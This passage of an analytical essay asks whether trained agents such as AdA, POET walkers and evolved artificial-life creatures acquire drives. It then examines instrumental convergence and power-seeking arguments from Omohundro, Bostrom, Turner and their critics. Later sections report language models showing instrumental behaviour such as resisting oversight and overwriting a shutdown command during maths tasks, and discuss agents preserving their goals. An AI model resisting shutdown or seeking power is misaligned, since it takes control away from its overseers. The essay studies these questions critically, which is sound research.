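Experimenting is a better candidate for a drive, because it isn't tied to one goal. A later DeepMind agent, AdA (Adaptive Agent), experiments more systematically. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) describes its world, XLand 2.0, where objects can also transform each other. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. The agent often can't see some or all of these rules, so it has to discover them.

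AdA attempts the same task several times in a row, for 10 to 40 seconds each. The world resets between attempts, but AdA keeps its memory. Its weights stay fixed, so any improvement comes from what it remembers. Unlike the earlier XLand agents, it receives its previous reward as an input, along with information about the attempt and the time.

The team trained the single-player version of AdA for 100 billion steps, drawing on 25 billion tasks, and tested it on 1,000 new ones. AdA improved with further attempts on more than 80% of the new tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as fast as human players, although the humans complained of lag. In a task called Wrong Pair Disappears, where combining the wrong objects leads to a dead end, AdA tried different pairs in its first one or two attempts. Once it found the right pair, it fetched those objects more and more efficiently. By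 the eighth attempt, it scored nearly as well as a version trained further on the test tasks. The team chose this example but reports seeing the same pattern across many tasks.

One comparison suggests that AdA does not have a strong tendency to explore for its own sake. When AdA had only a single attempt at each task, so that nothing it learned could help it later, it did as well as an agent that had only ever trained with single attempts. If it had a strong tendency to explore, it should have wasted time trying things out and scored lower. A weaker tendency might not show up in the overall scores.

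### SIMA 2 and generated worlds

DeepMind's more recent game-playing agents take their goals in ordinary language. Google DeepMind's announcement *SIMA 2* (November 2025) presents an agent built on the company's Gemini models and describes it as a companion that plays alongside a person. In the technical report of the same name, Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues (2025) also let Gemini set the agent's tasks and supply the rewards, so the agent could learn new skills without human examples.

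DeepMind also tested SIMA 2 in worlds that Genie 3, another of its systems, generates from text or images. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's latest AI agent learns by exploring unfamiliar games and AI-built worlds*, SIMA 2 completed tasks there but still struggles with long sequences of steps and has a limited memory. XLand's designers had to write the rules for generating worlds and goals, whereas trained models do much of that work for SIMA 2. The agent's goals still come from outside, from a person or Gemini, so its ability to practise alone is not evidence that it wants to practise. Observing how language-model agents play when they have no assigned task would reveal more about what they want.

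### Is experimenting a drive?

XLand agents experiment under many different goals, which could be because they have a drive for novelty or simply because experimenting is a good method. XLand goals are mostly about where objects and players are, so an agent that doesn't know what to do can usually improve its chances by moving things.

The first XLand agents also learned from predecessors trained with self reward-play, which gave reward for every switch between an unsatisfied and a satisfied goal. Later generations imitated those predecessors only in unrewarded states. An agent with that history could be expected to move objects around until its goal is satisfied and then stop, because the ordinary reward is given for every step on which the goal is satisfied. Its experimenting might be a habit that an unsatisfied goal triggers. But self reward-play can't be the whole explanation, because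 AdA also experiments and the Adaptive Agents Team used no such reward. In AdA's training, experimenting led to more reward because the tasks had hidden rules and the agent could attempt them repeatedly.

The four tests mostly favour a method over a drive:

1. In the cube game the agent stopped experimenting when its goal was satisfied. But carrying on could have cost it a point per step, so even an agent with some curiosity might have stopped.
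2. The agent throws, rearranges and freezes objects, so it has several means of changing its surroundings. It did not extend this to other players. In one task it had to lead a player that followed it around to a particular floor, and it never tried out how that player would respond. A broad curiosity should have included the other player.
3. Nobody offered the agents reward for leaving things alone when there was something new to try. AdA's single attempts come closest, and it lost nothing there.
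4. Experimenting rises and falls with whether the goal is satisfied, which the network represents internally. This looks a little like hunger, but the same would be true of anything the agent did only to reach its goal.

XLand would allow a better test with a kind of goal that Stooke and colleagues excluded from their evaluation. A goal such as "see the purple sphere or don't see it" is always satisfied, so the agent earns a point on every step whatever it does. If it experiments only to reach its goal, it has no reason to touch anything. The agent might not recognise that such an unfamiliar goal is satisfied, but the experimenter could check this with the probe that detects satisfied goals.

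If the agent recognised success and kept rearranging objects anyway, the experimenter could fix the objects to the floor. An agent acting out of habit would probably keep tugging at them, while one with a drive for novelty should look for something else to explore. The experimenter could then measure how much reward the agent would give up to explore. One of the 42 hand-designed tasks rewards the agent for staying where it starts, and Stooke and colleagues report only that it earned some reward there, which any agent would do on the first step. She could add something unfamiliar just out of reach and time how long the agent stays.

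## POET and simulated ecosystems

XLand's program generated tasks and kept those of the right difficulty. POET, an earlier algorithm, creates each new task by altering one that an agent can already handle. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, tested it on simulated two-legged walkers crossing obstacle courses. Each walker crosses its course alone and faces gaps and stumps rather than rivals, so the sequence of challenges is not an autocurriculum in the sense used here. The walkers still influence the sequence, because POET admits only courses that suit their current abilities.

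### Breeding obstacle courses

POET keeps a list of pairs, each with one course and one walker. It starts with a single pair, made up of a flat course and a walker whose neural network has random weights, and then repeats three operations.

POET creates new courses by mutation. A few numbers describe each course, such as the range of gap widths, the range of stump heights and the roughness of the ground. Once a walker scores at least 200 on its course, POET can copy the course and change some of the numbers, for example by widening the largest gaps by 0.4 units. It makes up to 512 candidates at a time and discards any on which the walker first scores below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). Among the rest, it favours courses unlike those it already has. In the main experiment, the list held 20 pairs, and new pairs replaced the oldest.

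It also trains each walker on its own course, using a method called evolution strategies. The program makes 512 slightly altered versions of the walker's weights $\theta$, sends each across the course and moves the weights towards the alterations that scored well:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E(\theta+\sigma\epsilon_i)\,\epsilon_i$$

Here $\epsilon_i$ is a random alteration, $E$ is the resulting score, $n$ is 512, $\sigma$ sets the size of the alterations and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Despite the name, no walker reproduces or dies in this update.

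Finally, POET regularly tests walkers on each other's courses. If a visitor beats the resident, immediately or after a little training there, a copy of the visitor replaces the resident.

The designers' reward is for progress:

$$r = 130\,\Delta x - 5\,\Delta\text{hull angle} - 0.00035\times\text{torque}$$

The walker earns points for the distance it moves forward, and loses a few for tilting its body and using its motors. If it falls, it loses 100 points and the run ends. Staying upright is therefore useful, but a walker that stands in one place for all 2,000 time steps earns almost nothing. A course counts as solved if the walker reaches the end with at least 230 points.

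### Direct training and other curricula

Wang and colleagues trained new walkers from scratch on five courses that POET had created and solved, making five attempts per course with the same training method. The best score on each course ranged from 13.6 to 39.6, far below 230. The walkers learned to move forward and then freeze in front of an obstacle. One lowered a foot to the bottom of the first wide gap and balanced there until time ran out.

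The reward is enough to explain why this walker stops at the gap, though an observer might call it afraid. Suppose the walker has 20 points when it reaches the edge. It keeps them if it stops, and ends with −80 if it jumps and falls. Even if every successful jump led to a final score of 230, jumping would score higher on average than stopping only if it worked at least about a third of the time. A beginner's jumps almost never work, so training eliminates jumping before the walker can get better at it.

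A gradual curriculum might avoid this trap. For each target course, Wang and colleagues started a walker on flat ground and raised the obstacles a step towards the target whenever it scored 200. This often worked for the easiest group of targets but failed for the two harder groups. The curriculum was given as many training steps as POET had used on the target's line of ancestors, which excludes the steps POET used on pairs that contributed nothing to that line. The targets also favoured POET, since they were all courses it had solved.

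*Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-ended Environment* (Stensby, Ellefsen and Glette, 2021) compared POET, which generates its own courses by a rule that people designed, with a curriculum built by hand. The walkers' leg sizes evolved along with the neural networks that controlled them. The hand-built curriculum rotated walkers through flat ground, pits, rough terrain, stumps and stairs every five generations, and made an obstacle harder once a walker scored 150 on it. POET produced more varied bodies, and its walkers did better on flat ground, but walkers from the hand-built curriculum did best on the hardest courses that neither group had seen.

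That result is weaker evidence against POET than it may seem. Each of Stensby and colleagues' runs took about 1,895 processor hours, roughly 3% of an original run's, and they note that their version of POET had not reached very difficult courses by the end. They also left out transfers in which a walker from another course first gets some training on the new one. Still, a person who knows which obstacles matter can apparently prepare walkers for unfamiliar courses with less computation than POET needs.

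### A walker that learned to stand up

The most instructive transfer began on flat ground, where a walker had learned to shuffle forward on its knees. At iteration 400, POET copied the course, added small stumps, and began training a copy of the walker there. The copy kept tripping because it crouched, but after several hundred iterations it learned to stand up and jump over the stumps. At iteration 1,175, it beat the kneeling walker on the original flat course and replaced it.

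With further training on flat ground, the upright walker became faster and wasted less energy, scoring 349. A kneeling walker with the same amount of training but no transfers scored 309 and never stood up in 3,000 iterations. Standing would have scored higher on flat ground all along, but the walker had no gradual way of learning it there. Kneeling worked so badly on the stumps that the walker had to change its gait.

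About half of all replacement attempts in the three main runs brought in a better walker. In three further runs without any transfer, POET solved none of the courses in the most difficult category. Transfer is therefore important to POET's success, although nobody can predict on which course a walker will learn something useful for another.

The walker kept its upright gait after the stumps had gone, but standing also earned more reward on flat ground. The gait could therefore have lasted because of that reward, rather than because the walker had acquired a preference for standing.

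### Enhanced POET and challenges chosen by models

The original POET measured how new a course was by comparing the numbers that described it with those of earlier courses, which works only if designers can describe every course with a short list of numbers. Enhanced POET, which Wang and a larger team published in 2020, instead compares how the existing walkers rank on each course. Two courses that produce the same ranking count as similar, whatever they look like. Enhanced POET also used small networks to draw more varied terrain, tested transfers with less computation, and kept a running count of the new courses it had both created and solved, to measure whether the process was still making progress.

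More recent systems use a language or vision model to choose challenges. LLM-POET adds a language model to POET. OMNI and its successor OMNI-EPIC use a language model to judge which tasks people would find interesting, and OMNI-EPIC also generates code for its environments. The newest example, from July 2026, is *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026), which trained teams of soldiers for small battles in the video game StarCraft II. After each round of training, a video model received a recording of one battle, the team's win rate and a list of earlier tasks, and recommended the next task.

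The recording can contain information that the score leaves out. In one case, a team clearly outnumbered its enemies but then lost to the last one. The team's win rate was 0%, so a program using only the score could not have detected that the team was close to winning. The video model kept the team on the same task, and the team's win rate rose to about 80%.

Pantè and colleagues then gave each team the same amount of further training on three battles that none of the curricula had included:

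| How the earlier tasks were chosen | 10 marines against 11 | 3 Stalkers against 4 Zealots | 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier training | 40% | 4% | 16% |
| At random | 49% | 0% | 59% |
| By a numerical score (better of two versions) | 4% | 0% | 3% |
| By the same model without video | 51% | 0% | 21% |
| By the model with video | 53% | 84% | 76% |

The video made a large difference in two battles and almost none with the marines. Results also varied a good deal across the five runs of each method. The model chose from a fixed list of battles, so unlike POET, it couldn't create new kinds of challenges.

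Worlds can also be generated automatically without a language model. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) trained agents entirely inside a world model, a network that had learned from recordings to generate what the agent would see next. Their program returned most often to starting points from which the agent had done better than it predicted, since it seemed to have the most to learn there.

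In all these systems, the program that chooses the tasks favours novelty, interest or learning progress. But the StarCraft teams received no reward for taking on an interesting battle, and POET's walkers received none for crossing a new kind of course.

### Worlds without a score

Simulated ecosystems can select agents without a program that ranks them. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) describe one in which agents die when they run out of energy and decide when to have offspring. Births and deaths are independent, so the population can grow, shrink or die out. *Adaptation of Mutation Rates in a Simple Model of Evolution* (Bedau and Seymour, 1995) describes a simpler world, where survival and reproduction depend on agents' metabolism and on how well they find a periodically replenished resource. Designers still write the rules for energy, food and birth, but selection results from how agents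 fare under those rules.

Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, consists of short computer programs that copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. Some programs lost their own copying instructions and became parasites that used their neighbours' instead. These programs have no neural networks and learn nothing. A parasite spreads because it is short and quick to copy, and nothing in it represents copying as an aim.

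In Larry Yaeger's Polyworld, from the 1990s, creatures with neural networks and simple vision eat, fight and mate. In one early version, having a child used none of the parents' energy, and some creatures evolved to stay in one place, mate and eat their own offspring. When survival is the only criterion, the outcome can be far from what the designer had in mind. Polyworld's creatures also learn, because connections between units that are active together grow stronger, whether the result was good or bad for the creature.

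### An inborn teacher

David Ackley and Michael Littman asked whether learning could occur when natural selection was the only feedback. They gave their creatures a way to tell good results from bad ones, a method they introduced in 1991. *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) describes the experiments.

Each creature inherits two neural networks. The action network chooses what to do, and the evaluation network rates how good the creature's current situation is. The evaluation network stays the same throughout the creature's life and trains the action network through changes in its rating:

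$$r_t = E(s_t) - E(s_{t-1})$$

If the rating $E$ goes up after an action, the creature becomes more likely to repeat that action in a similar situation. If $E$ goes down, the creature becomes less likely to repeat it. Suppose a creature next to a plant rates its situation at 0.4, eats the plant and now rates it at 0.6. The increase of 0.2 strengthens eating. A creature with a badly wired evaluation network might lower its rating by 0.2 after eating the same plant, learn to avoid eating and starve.

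Nothing in the simulation corrects such a creature during its life, but it leaves fewer offspring, and so fewer copies of its evaluation network. Offspring inherit the starting weights of both networks, with variation, but not what their parents learned. Selection therefore shapes the evaluation network, which in turn shapes the creature's behaviour. The value function in hide-and-seek had a similar role, but it was trained on a reward that OpenAI wrote.

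Ackley and Littman compared populations that could both evolve and learn with populations that could do only one. Populations that could do both survived to the end of the simulation more often. The researchers also ran one well-adapted population far beyond the original time limit to see how stable it was.

The comparison with evolution alone shows that learning during life helped. The comparison with learning alone is harder to interpret, because evolution could improve both the evaluation network and the behaviour creatures were born with. To separate these effects, one could start every creature with random behaviour and compare evolved evaluation networks with random ones.

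Evolution also had a fairly easy problem to solve. In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, Batali and Grundy (1996) point out that the evaluation network received the creature's health and energy as inputs, which determined whether it reproduced or died. Evolution had to find little more than the rule that more of either is better. Batali and Grundy define a motivation system as any mechanism that rates actions by their likely effect on reproduction, and argue that at least one such system must be inborn. If an animal learned all its standards, it would need an earlier standard to judge whether it was learning the right ones, and so on without end.

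Batali and Grundy then removed the direct clues. In one of their worlds, a situation consists of four switches, and each of the four actions flips one switch. Having two switches on raises the creature's fitness, having three or four on lowers it, and having none or one on has no effect. The creature perceives only the switches. In some cases, populations still evolved motivation systems accurate enough for learning to improve behaviour.

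These systems also systematically misrepresented the world, often in ways that helped. For instance, an evaluation that exaggerates the value of an early step could lead a creature to a good situation sooner than an accurate evaluation would. A creature can therefore learn to pursue something other than what contributes to its fitness, even when selection is working well.

Learning can also help a behaviour become innate, so that later generations have less need to learn it. *Learning and evolution* describes how this happens, an idea that goes back to the psychologist James Mark Baldwin in 1896. Learning keeps imperfect individuals alive long enough to reproduce, but the time it takes puts them at a disadvantage against individuals born knowing what to do. In some of Batali and Grundy's worlds, behaviour that early generations had to learn became increasingly inborn. A creature from a later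 generation might then approach food because of its inherited action network, regardless of what its evaluation network would have taught it.

*Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) describes a simulated ecosystem in which agents' rewards can change during their lifetimes. The population of learning agents faced changes that threatened its survival. The agents gave up a harmful behaviour that they had originally found rewarding, and they adapted to new items in their world without anyone rewriting their rewards. Adjustable rewards make these agents more flexible than Ackley and Littman's creatures, whose bad evaluations could be corrected only in later generations. They also make a lasting drive less likely, at least for outcomes that keep turning out badly.

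### Rewards for helping relatives

Evolution can also favour helping others, if they carry the same genes. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, wrote this into the reward. Each agent has a short list of genes, and $h$ is the share of genes on which two agents match. An agent receives its own payoff plus everyone else's, weighted by relatedness:

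$$r_i^* = r_i + \sum_{j\neq i} h(g_i,g_j)\,r_j$$

The agents played the prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating lowers an agent's reward by $c$ and raises its partner's by $b$. With ordinary rewards, an agent always does better by refusing. With the weighted reward, cooperating changes the agent's total reward by $hb - c$, so it gains by cooperating whenever $hb > c$. This condition is Hamilton's rule, which biologists use to explain when helping relatives can spread.

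Sixty-four agents, one for each possible combination of six two-valued genes, learned whether to cooperate with each opponent. They could recognise individuals but not see their genes. If $b$ is 2 and $c$ is 1, an agent gains by helping an opponent that shares four of its six genes, because $hb$ is 1.33, which is more than $c$. It loses by helping one that shares only two. The agents learned to cooperate according to this rule. Without the weighted reward, they all refused to cooperate.

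In another experiment, agents couldn't tell their opponents apart, so they had to treat everyone alike. Cooperation was more common when they mostly met members of their own genetic community. This also agrees with biology, where animals that stay near their birthplace are more likely to meet relatives.

Hamilton's rule follows from the reward by one line of algebra, so the match with it is less surprising than it sounds. The experiment shows that simple learners can find the behaviour this reward favours, but not that selection can produce a concern for relatives, since the genes never changed and no agent was born or died.

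Rosseau and colleagues plan to move to a world where agents gather food, fight and reproduce. They hypothesize, but have not yet tested, that this will lead to an arms race, with each new strategy creating problems for the others, and to alliances that don't divide neatly into teams. For example, an agent closely related to two others that are hostile to each other might learn to mediate between them.

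### From a gait to a drive

A POET gait is a poor candidate for a drive. The walker's network turns 24 measurements, such as joint positions and distances to the ground, directly into forces on its four joints. It has no memory and no energy level that could make it walk more or less readily. It does show skill, because it can adjust its steps to the obstacles in front of it. If an experimenter disabled a knee, the walker might keep going or fall over, but its frozen network couldn't find another way to reach the end. POET could train it to do so, but the correction would then come from the designers' reward.

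An evolved evaluation network remains part of the creature and keeps correcting its behavior. If an experimenter swapped the creature's left and right turns, it would at first turn away from food. Its ratings would then fall or fail to rise, and its action network could learn the new controls. The creature could therefore pass the second test, finding new means to the same kind of outcome, without outside help.

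The result of the first test, whether the behaviour continues once it brings no benefit, depends on what the network rates highly. Suppose the experimenter replaced the plants with lookalikes that contain no energy. If the network responds only to energy, eating the lookalikes won't improve its rating, and the creature should gradually stop. Eating was then an instrumental goal, and keeping energy high is the candidate drive. If the network responds to the sight of plants, the creature might keep seeking them while it starves.

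The objection that an agent has only learned to earn its training reward is weaker for a creature that follows its rating than for the capture-the-flag agents. Those agents' reward table belonged to the training program, whereas the evaluation network is inside the creature, and the only standard outside it is survival and reproduction. If the creature keeps pursuing something that no longer helps with either, a later generation may lose the tendency, but the creature itself will keep it.

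The fourth test also favours Ackley and Littman's creatures, because their evaluation networks receive health and energy directly. The same plant could therefore be worth more to a hungry creature than to a full one, just as salt was worth more to the sodium-depleted rats. Whether this happened would depend on the weights that evolved.

Survival results don't show whether a creature would give up something else for the outcome it rates highly, which is the third test, or how much of its behaviour comes from the evaluation network and how much was inborn. Exchanging evaluation networks between two creatures with the same action network would help separate these two influences. If one creature then learned to seek what the other had sought, and kept seeking it even when this left it with less energy or fewer offspring, the evaluation network would be the source of something very close to a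 drive.

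## The argument that useful subgoals amount to drives

Ackley and Littman's creatures came close to having drives because each inherited a network that rated its situation. A well-known argument about advanced AI suggests that capable agents would acquire drives without any such inheritance, because some outcomes are useful whatever an agent is trying to do. It has four steps:

1. A capable agent chooses actions for their consequences.
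2. Some outcomes, such as controlling objects, staying in play and disabling rivals, help with almost any objective.
3. So trained agents will come to seek these outcomes.
4. An agent that reliably seeks an outcome has a drive towards it.

The hiders who locked ramps and walled in seekers look like good examples.

### Omohundro and Bostrom

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, avoid harm and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) illustrates the drive to acquire resources with a chess-playing robot. The robot needs computing power and could spend money on chess books and tutors, so it will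 develop subgoals of getting more of both.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals, because reaching them would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. For example, an agent that wants to count the grains of sand on a beach has a reason to keep existing, even if it does not value its own survival, because otherwise the counting stops. Bostrom used the thesis to predict the behaviour of agents whose final goals are unknown. He mainly had a superintelligence in mind, since a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would help it.

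### One end state against three

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of this argument into a theorem. Alex Turner later argued that trained agents need not pursue reward.

Suppose an agent stands at a junction. If it goes left, it reaches state A and stays there for good. If it goes right, it can choose among states B, C and D, and then stays in the one it chose. A computer draws a reward for each of the four states at random, independently and from the same distribution. The agent maximises its average reward over an endless future, so only its final state matters. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right is best three times in four. With 99 states on the right, going right would be best 99 times in 100.

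The theorem doesn't depend on random draws. Suppose the rewards are 9 for A, 4 for B, 2 for C and 1 for D, so that going left is best. Of the 24 ways to assign these numbers to the four states, six give A the 9, and going right is best in the other 18. Turner and colleagues proved that the action leading to more end states is always best in at least as many assignments as the other action, provided that its set of end states contains a copy of the other action's set. Here, swapping the rewards of A and B turns any reward function that favours left into one that favours right.

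They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well the agent could do on average across many reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the return of the best policy for reward function $R$. The formula leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence, and the fraction in front converts the total into an average per step. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the agent has a power of 1/2 after going left and 3/4 after going right, because the highest of three draws averages 3/4.

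In Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost is stuck in one "game over" state, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including those unrelated to the game's usual score.

However, the action that leads to more power is not always the better choice. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a small example in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is best for only a third of reward functions. Power is an average, so a few very good outcomes can raise it even if the action is usually not the best one.

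### Locked ramps and trapped seekers

Training favours actions with good consequences, but the first premise is about the trained agent. A hider might compare what would happen with and without a locked ramp, or it might just have learned to lock ramps when it sees them. Rob Bensinger, quoted in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, argued that instrumental convergence is a property of plans themselves, whatever produces them. If most successful ways of hiding from ramp-using seekers include putting the ramps out of reach, a process that searches for successful behaviour will tend to find one that does. That could explain why the hiders lock ramps even if the first premise is false of them, but it also gives us less reason to credit them with a drive.

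The second premise fits the ramps poorly. Locking the ramps helped the hiders only after the seekers had learned to climb them. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that convergence arguments need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If promoting a goal means making success more likely, locking a ramp promotes hiding at one stage of training and not at another. An agent rewarded for reaching high places would do better with the ramps unlocked.

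Trapped seekers are a better example, because an opponent that can't move can't interfere with much. Trapping them would presumably have helped in the ordinary game too, since boxes block the view, but hiders in that game learned to wall themselves in instead. The trap appeared only in the variant where seekers earned points by eating. An outcome can therefore be useful without agents learning to seek it.

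The theorem also covers only what one agent should do in a fixed environment, so little about rivals follows from it. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when policies that seek power tend to disempower other agents. They conjecture that optimal agents would often accumulate resources at others' expense, but they haven't proved it.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects more broadly that a chess program's goals have meaning only within the set of possibilities people defined for it, so more computing power would not lead it to seek victory outside the game. This is a reasonable doubt about the robot that hires tutors, at least if it is an ordinary chess program. The objection doesn't apply to ramps and seekers, which are inside the simulator. Box surfing also showed that such a set can contain possibilities its designers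 didn't know about.

### Many possible rewards, one trained network

The theorem concerns optimal policies and counts over many possible rewards, but the hiders learned from one known reward and their policies were surely not optimal. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows exactly what state it is in, whereas the hiders could not see the whole arena. Turner and colleagues acknowledge these limits but expect their main conclusions to generalise. They also acknowledge that designers try to choose good rewards, so the reward an agent gets is not a random pick from all the rearrangements.

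We don't know what goal a network has learned, so one could apply the theorem to that goal. But training doesn't produce this goal at random either. Whatever the hiders pursue must have coincided with staying hidden in millions of games.

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli drop the assumption of optimality and consider any procedure whose choice depends on an adjustable setting, or parameter. Suppose a procedure has a dial numbered 1 to 6 and chooses outcome A at 1 and outcome B at every other number. Turning the dial can redirect it from A to B, so it is retargetable, unlike a procedure that chooses A at every setting. Turner and Tadepalli show that retargetable procedures, even ones as simple as this, lead to the larger set of outcomes at most settings.

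For hide-and-seek, the procedure could be the whole training process, and the dial could be the reward formula. OpenAI's food experiments suggest that this process is retargetable to some extent, since different rewards led to different strategies. This answers the objection about optimality, but the result still concerns most reward formulas, and may not hold for the one OpenAI used.

It also doesn't show what the finished network will do in a new situation. The XLand agents, which take their goal as an input, would be better test subjects than the hiders. An experimenter could give one of them thousands of goals and record how often it puts itself in a position from which it could also reach other goals. If it did so under most goals, that would support the third premise. The experimenter would still need to check whether the agent kept doing this when it no longer helped.

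### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

Philosophers have questioned the step from the second premise to the third. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes the claim that something would be useful to have from the claim that it would be rational to pursue, which Bostrom's thesis combines. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, a hider would benefit from having every spare box locked, but locking them takes time that it needs to build its fort.

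Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that agents usually have several goals. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. This objection is weaker for the hiders, which were rewarded for little besides hiding.

Gallow then asks what an ideally rational agent would do if its desires were a random sample of all possible desires. In a single choice between two options, it is equally likely to prefer either. In a series of choices, it is more likely to keep further choices open. One of his examples is a game in which the agent can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's. With four prizes, and an agent that cares only about which one it gets, it should wait on the first day three times in four. This is the same result as at the junction,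 so Gallow accepts the mathematics behind that example. He also finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance and, in many decisions, towards keeping one's present desires. (*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the last of these, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.)

He denies that these biases amount to seeking survival, resources or power. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Other things being equal, an agent with random desires is more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices, so the preference for options puts its survival at risk.

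In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends convergence. He compares situations by the probabilities an agent could give to each outcome. One situation gives the agent more power than another if it lets the agent achieve everything the other does and something extra. He proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the situation that gives it more power. Survival usually gives an agent more power in this sense, since a living agent could, by doing nothing, bring about roughly what would follow its death. An agent might also give something up or take a risk to gain such power, so the result isn't true merely by definition. In Gallow's roulette game, neither option includes everything the other offers, so the proof doesn't predict which one an agent would choose.

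Counting options can mislead as well. In another of Tarsney's examples, an agent can accept a gamble with a 1/2 chance of prize X and a 1/3 chance of prize Y, or move on to choose between two other gambles. One gives X a 1/3 chance and Y a 1/2 chance, and the other gives X a 1/6 chance and Y a 2/3 chance. All three gambles leave a 1/6 chance of a third prize. Moving on gives the agent more gambles to choose from, but the agent benefits only if it prefers Y to X, and an agent with random goals is equally likely to prefer X.

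Tarsney concludes that power is a convergent goal in a limited sense, but that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. For example, a hider who spends the preparation phase locking ramps loses the chance to do something else, so neither choice keeps open every option the other does. He expects convergence to be more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Hiders who have sealed in all the seekers come closest, since they can do what they like with everything outside the trap. But these hiders were trained on a reward that directly favoured stopping the seekers, so their behaviour doesn't show that agents with other goals would do the same.

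### Measurements in language models

Recent measurements of instrumental behaviour, such as seeking resources or resisting oversight, come from language models rather than agents trained in games. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested versions of the language model OLMo-3 saved before and during reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The rate of instrumental behaviour was 25.0% before this stage, rose to 46.1% near step 200, and fell to 11.8% by the end. In preliminary results for a version with 32 billion parameters, the rate fell from 35.5% to 22.4% over the same stage.

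This counts against a simple form of the third premise, in which more reinforcement learning always produces more seeking of useful subgoals. It doesn't refute the theorem, which allows for rewards that don't favour power. Resources and resistance may have been of little use in the checked tasks, in which case training could have removed behaviour that no longer increased reward.

Such studies also depend on what researchers count as seeking power. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) notes that researchers often use proxies, such as whether a model refuses to shut down. In one experiment, models working through maths problems sometimes overwrote a shutdown command. A model might do this to finish the problems or because it has a drive to keep running. Giving it the same command after the last problem would help distinguish between these explanations.

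### When the subgoal stops being useful

Even if the first three premises were true, the fourth would still depend on how "drive" is defined. Omohundro counts any tendency that appears by default as a drive. Bostrom avoided the word because it suggests an inner tug that willpower may sometimes resist. He observed that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent goal for people today, but nobody would say that people have a drive to do it. In the terms used here, it is an instrumental goal, and most people would stop filing if governments abolished income tax.

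A defender could reply that this distinction rarely matters in practice. If survival helps with nearly every goal in nearly every situation, an agent that values it only as a means will act much like one that values it for itself. That is a fair point about survival, but it doesn't apply to locked ramps, which are useless when there are no seekers to keep out.

The first premise makes a drive less likely. If a hider chooses actions for their consequences and can tell that no seekers are coming, it should leave the ramps alone. The convergence argument gives reason to expect agents to seek useful things while they are useful, but a drive has to persist after they stop being useful. A hider could develop such a drive if it trained only in games with seekers and learned to value locked ramps without learning when they matter.

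## The argument from natural selection

Another argument for expecting drives in trained agents is based on natural selection, which produced lasting drives toward useful outcomes. Sugar helped early humans survive, and people still crave it where they have far more than they need.

Natural selection favoured one quantity, inclusive fitness. This is roughly how many copies of its genes an organism passes on, through its own offspring and those it helps relatives to raise. The animals it produced want food, sex, warmth and company, but not fitness itself. Training a network for a long time on one reward is supposedly the same kind of process, because it also keeps whatever scores well. If so, long training should also produce drives that differ from the reward.

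Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the dangers of AI, rely on the comparison between natural selection and AI training in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue, as *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* summarises it, that evolution optimised people purely for reproduction, yet people don't mind using condoms, so there is no reason to expect training to go any better.

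The claims about evolution are mostly sound. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution has no goals, but a commenter on that essay replied that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights step by step to improve its score, has none either. Many people want children, so their goals are closer to fitness than the argument suggests, though hardly anyone plans their life around how many copies of their genes they leave. The main dispute is whether training resembles evolution.

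### When a network has an objective of its own

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines when training might produce a network that pursues an objective of its own. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possibilities, such as plans, for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching.

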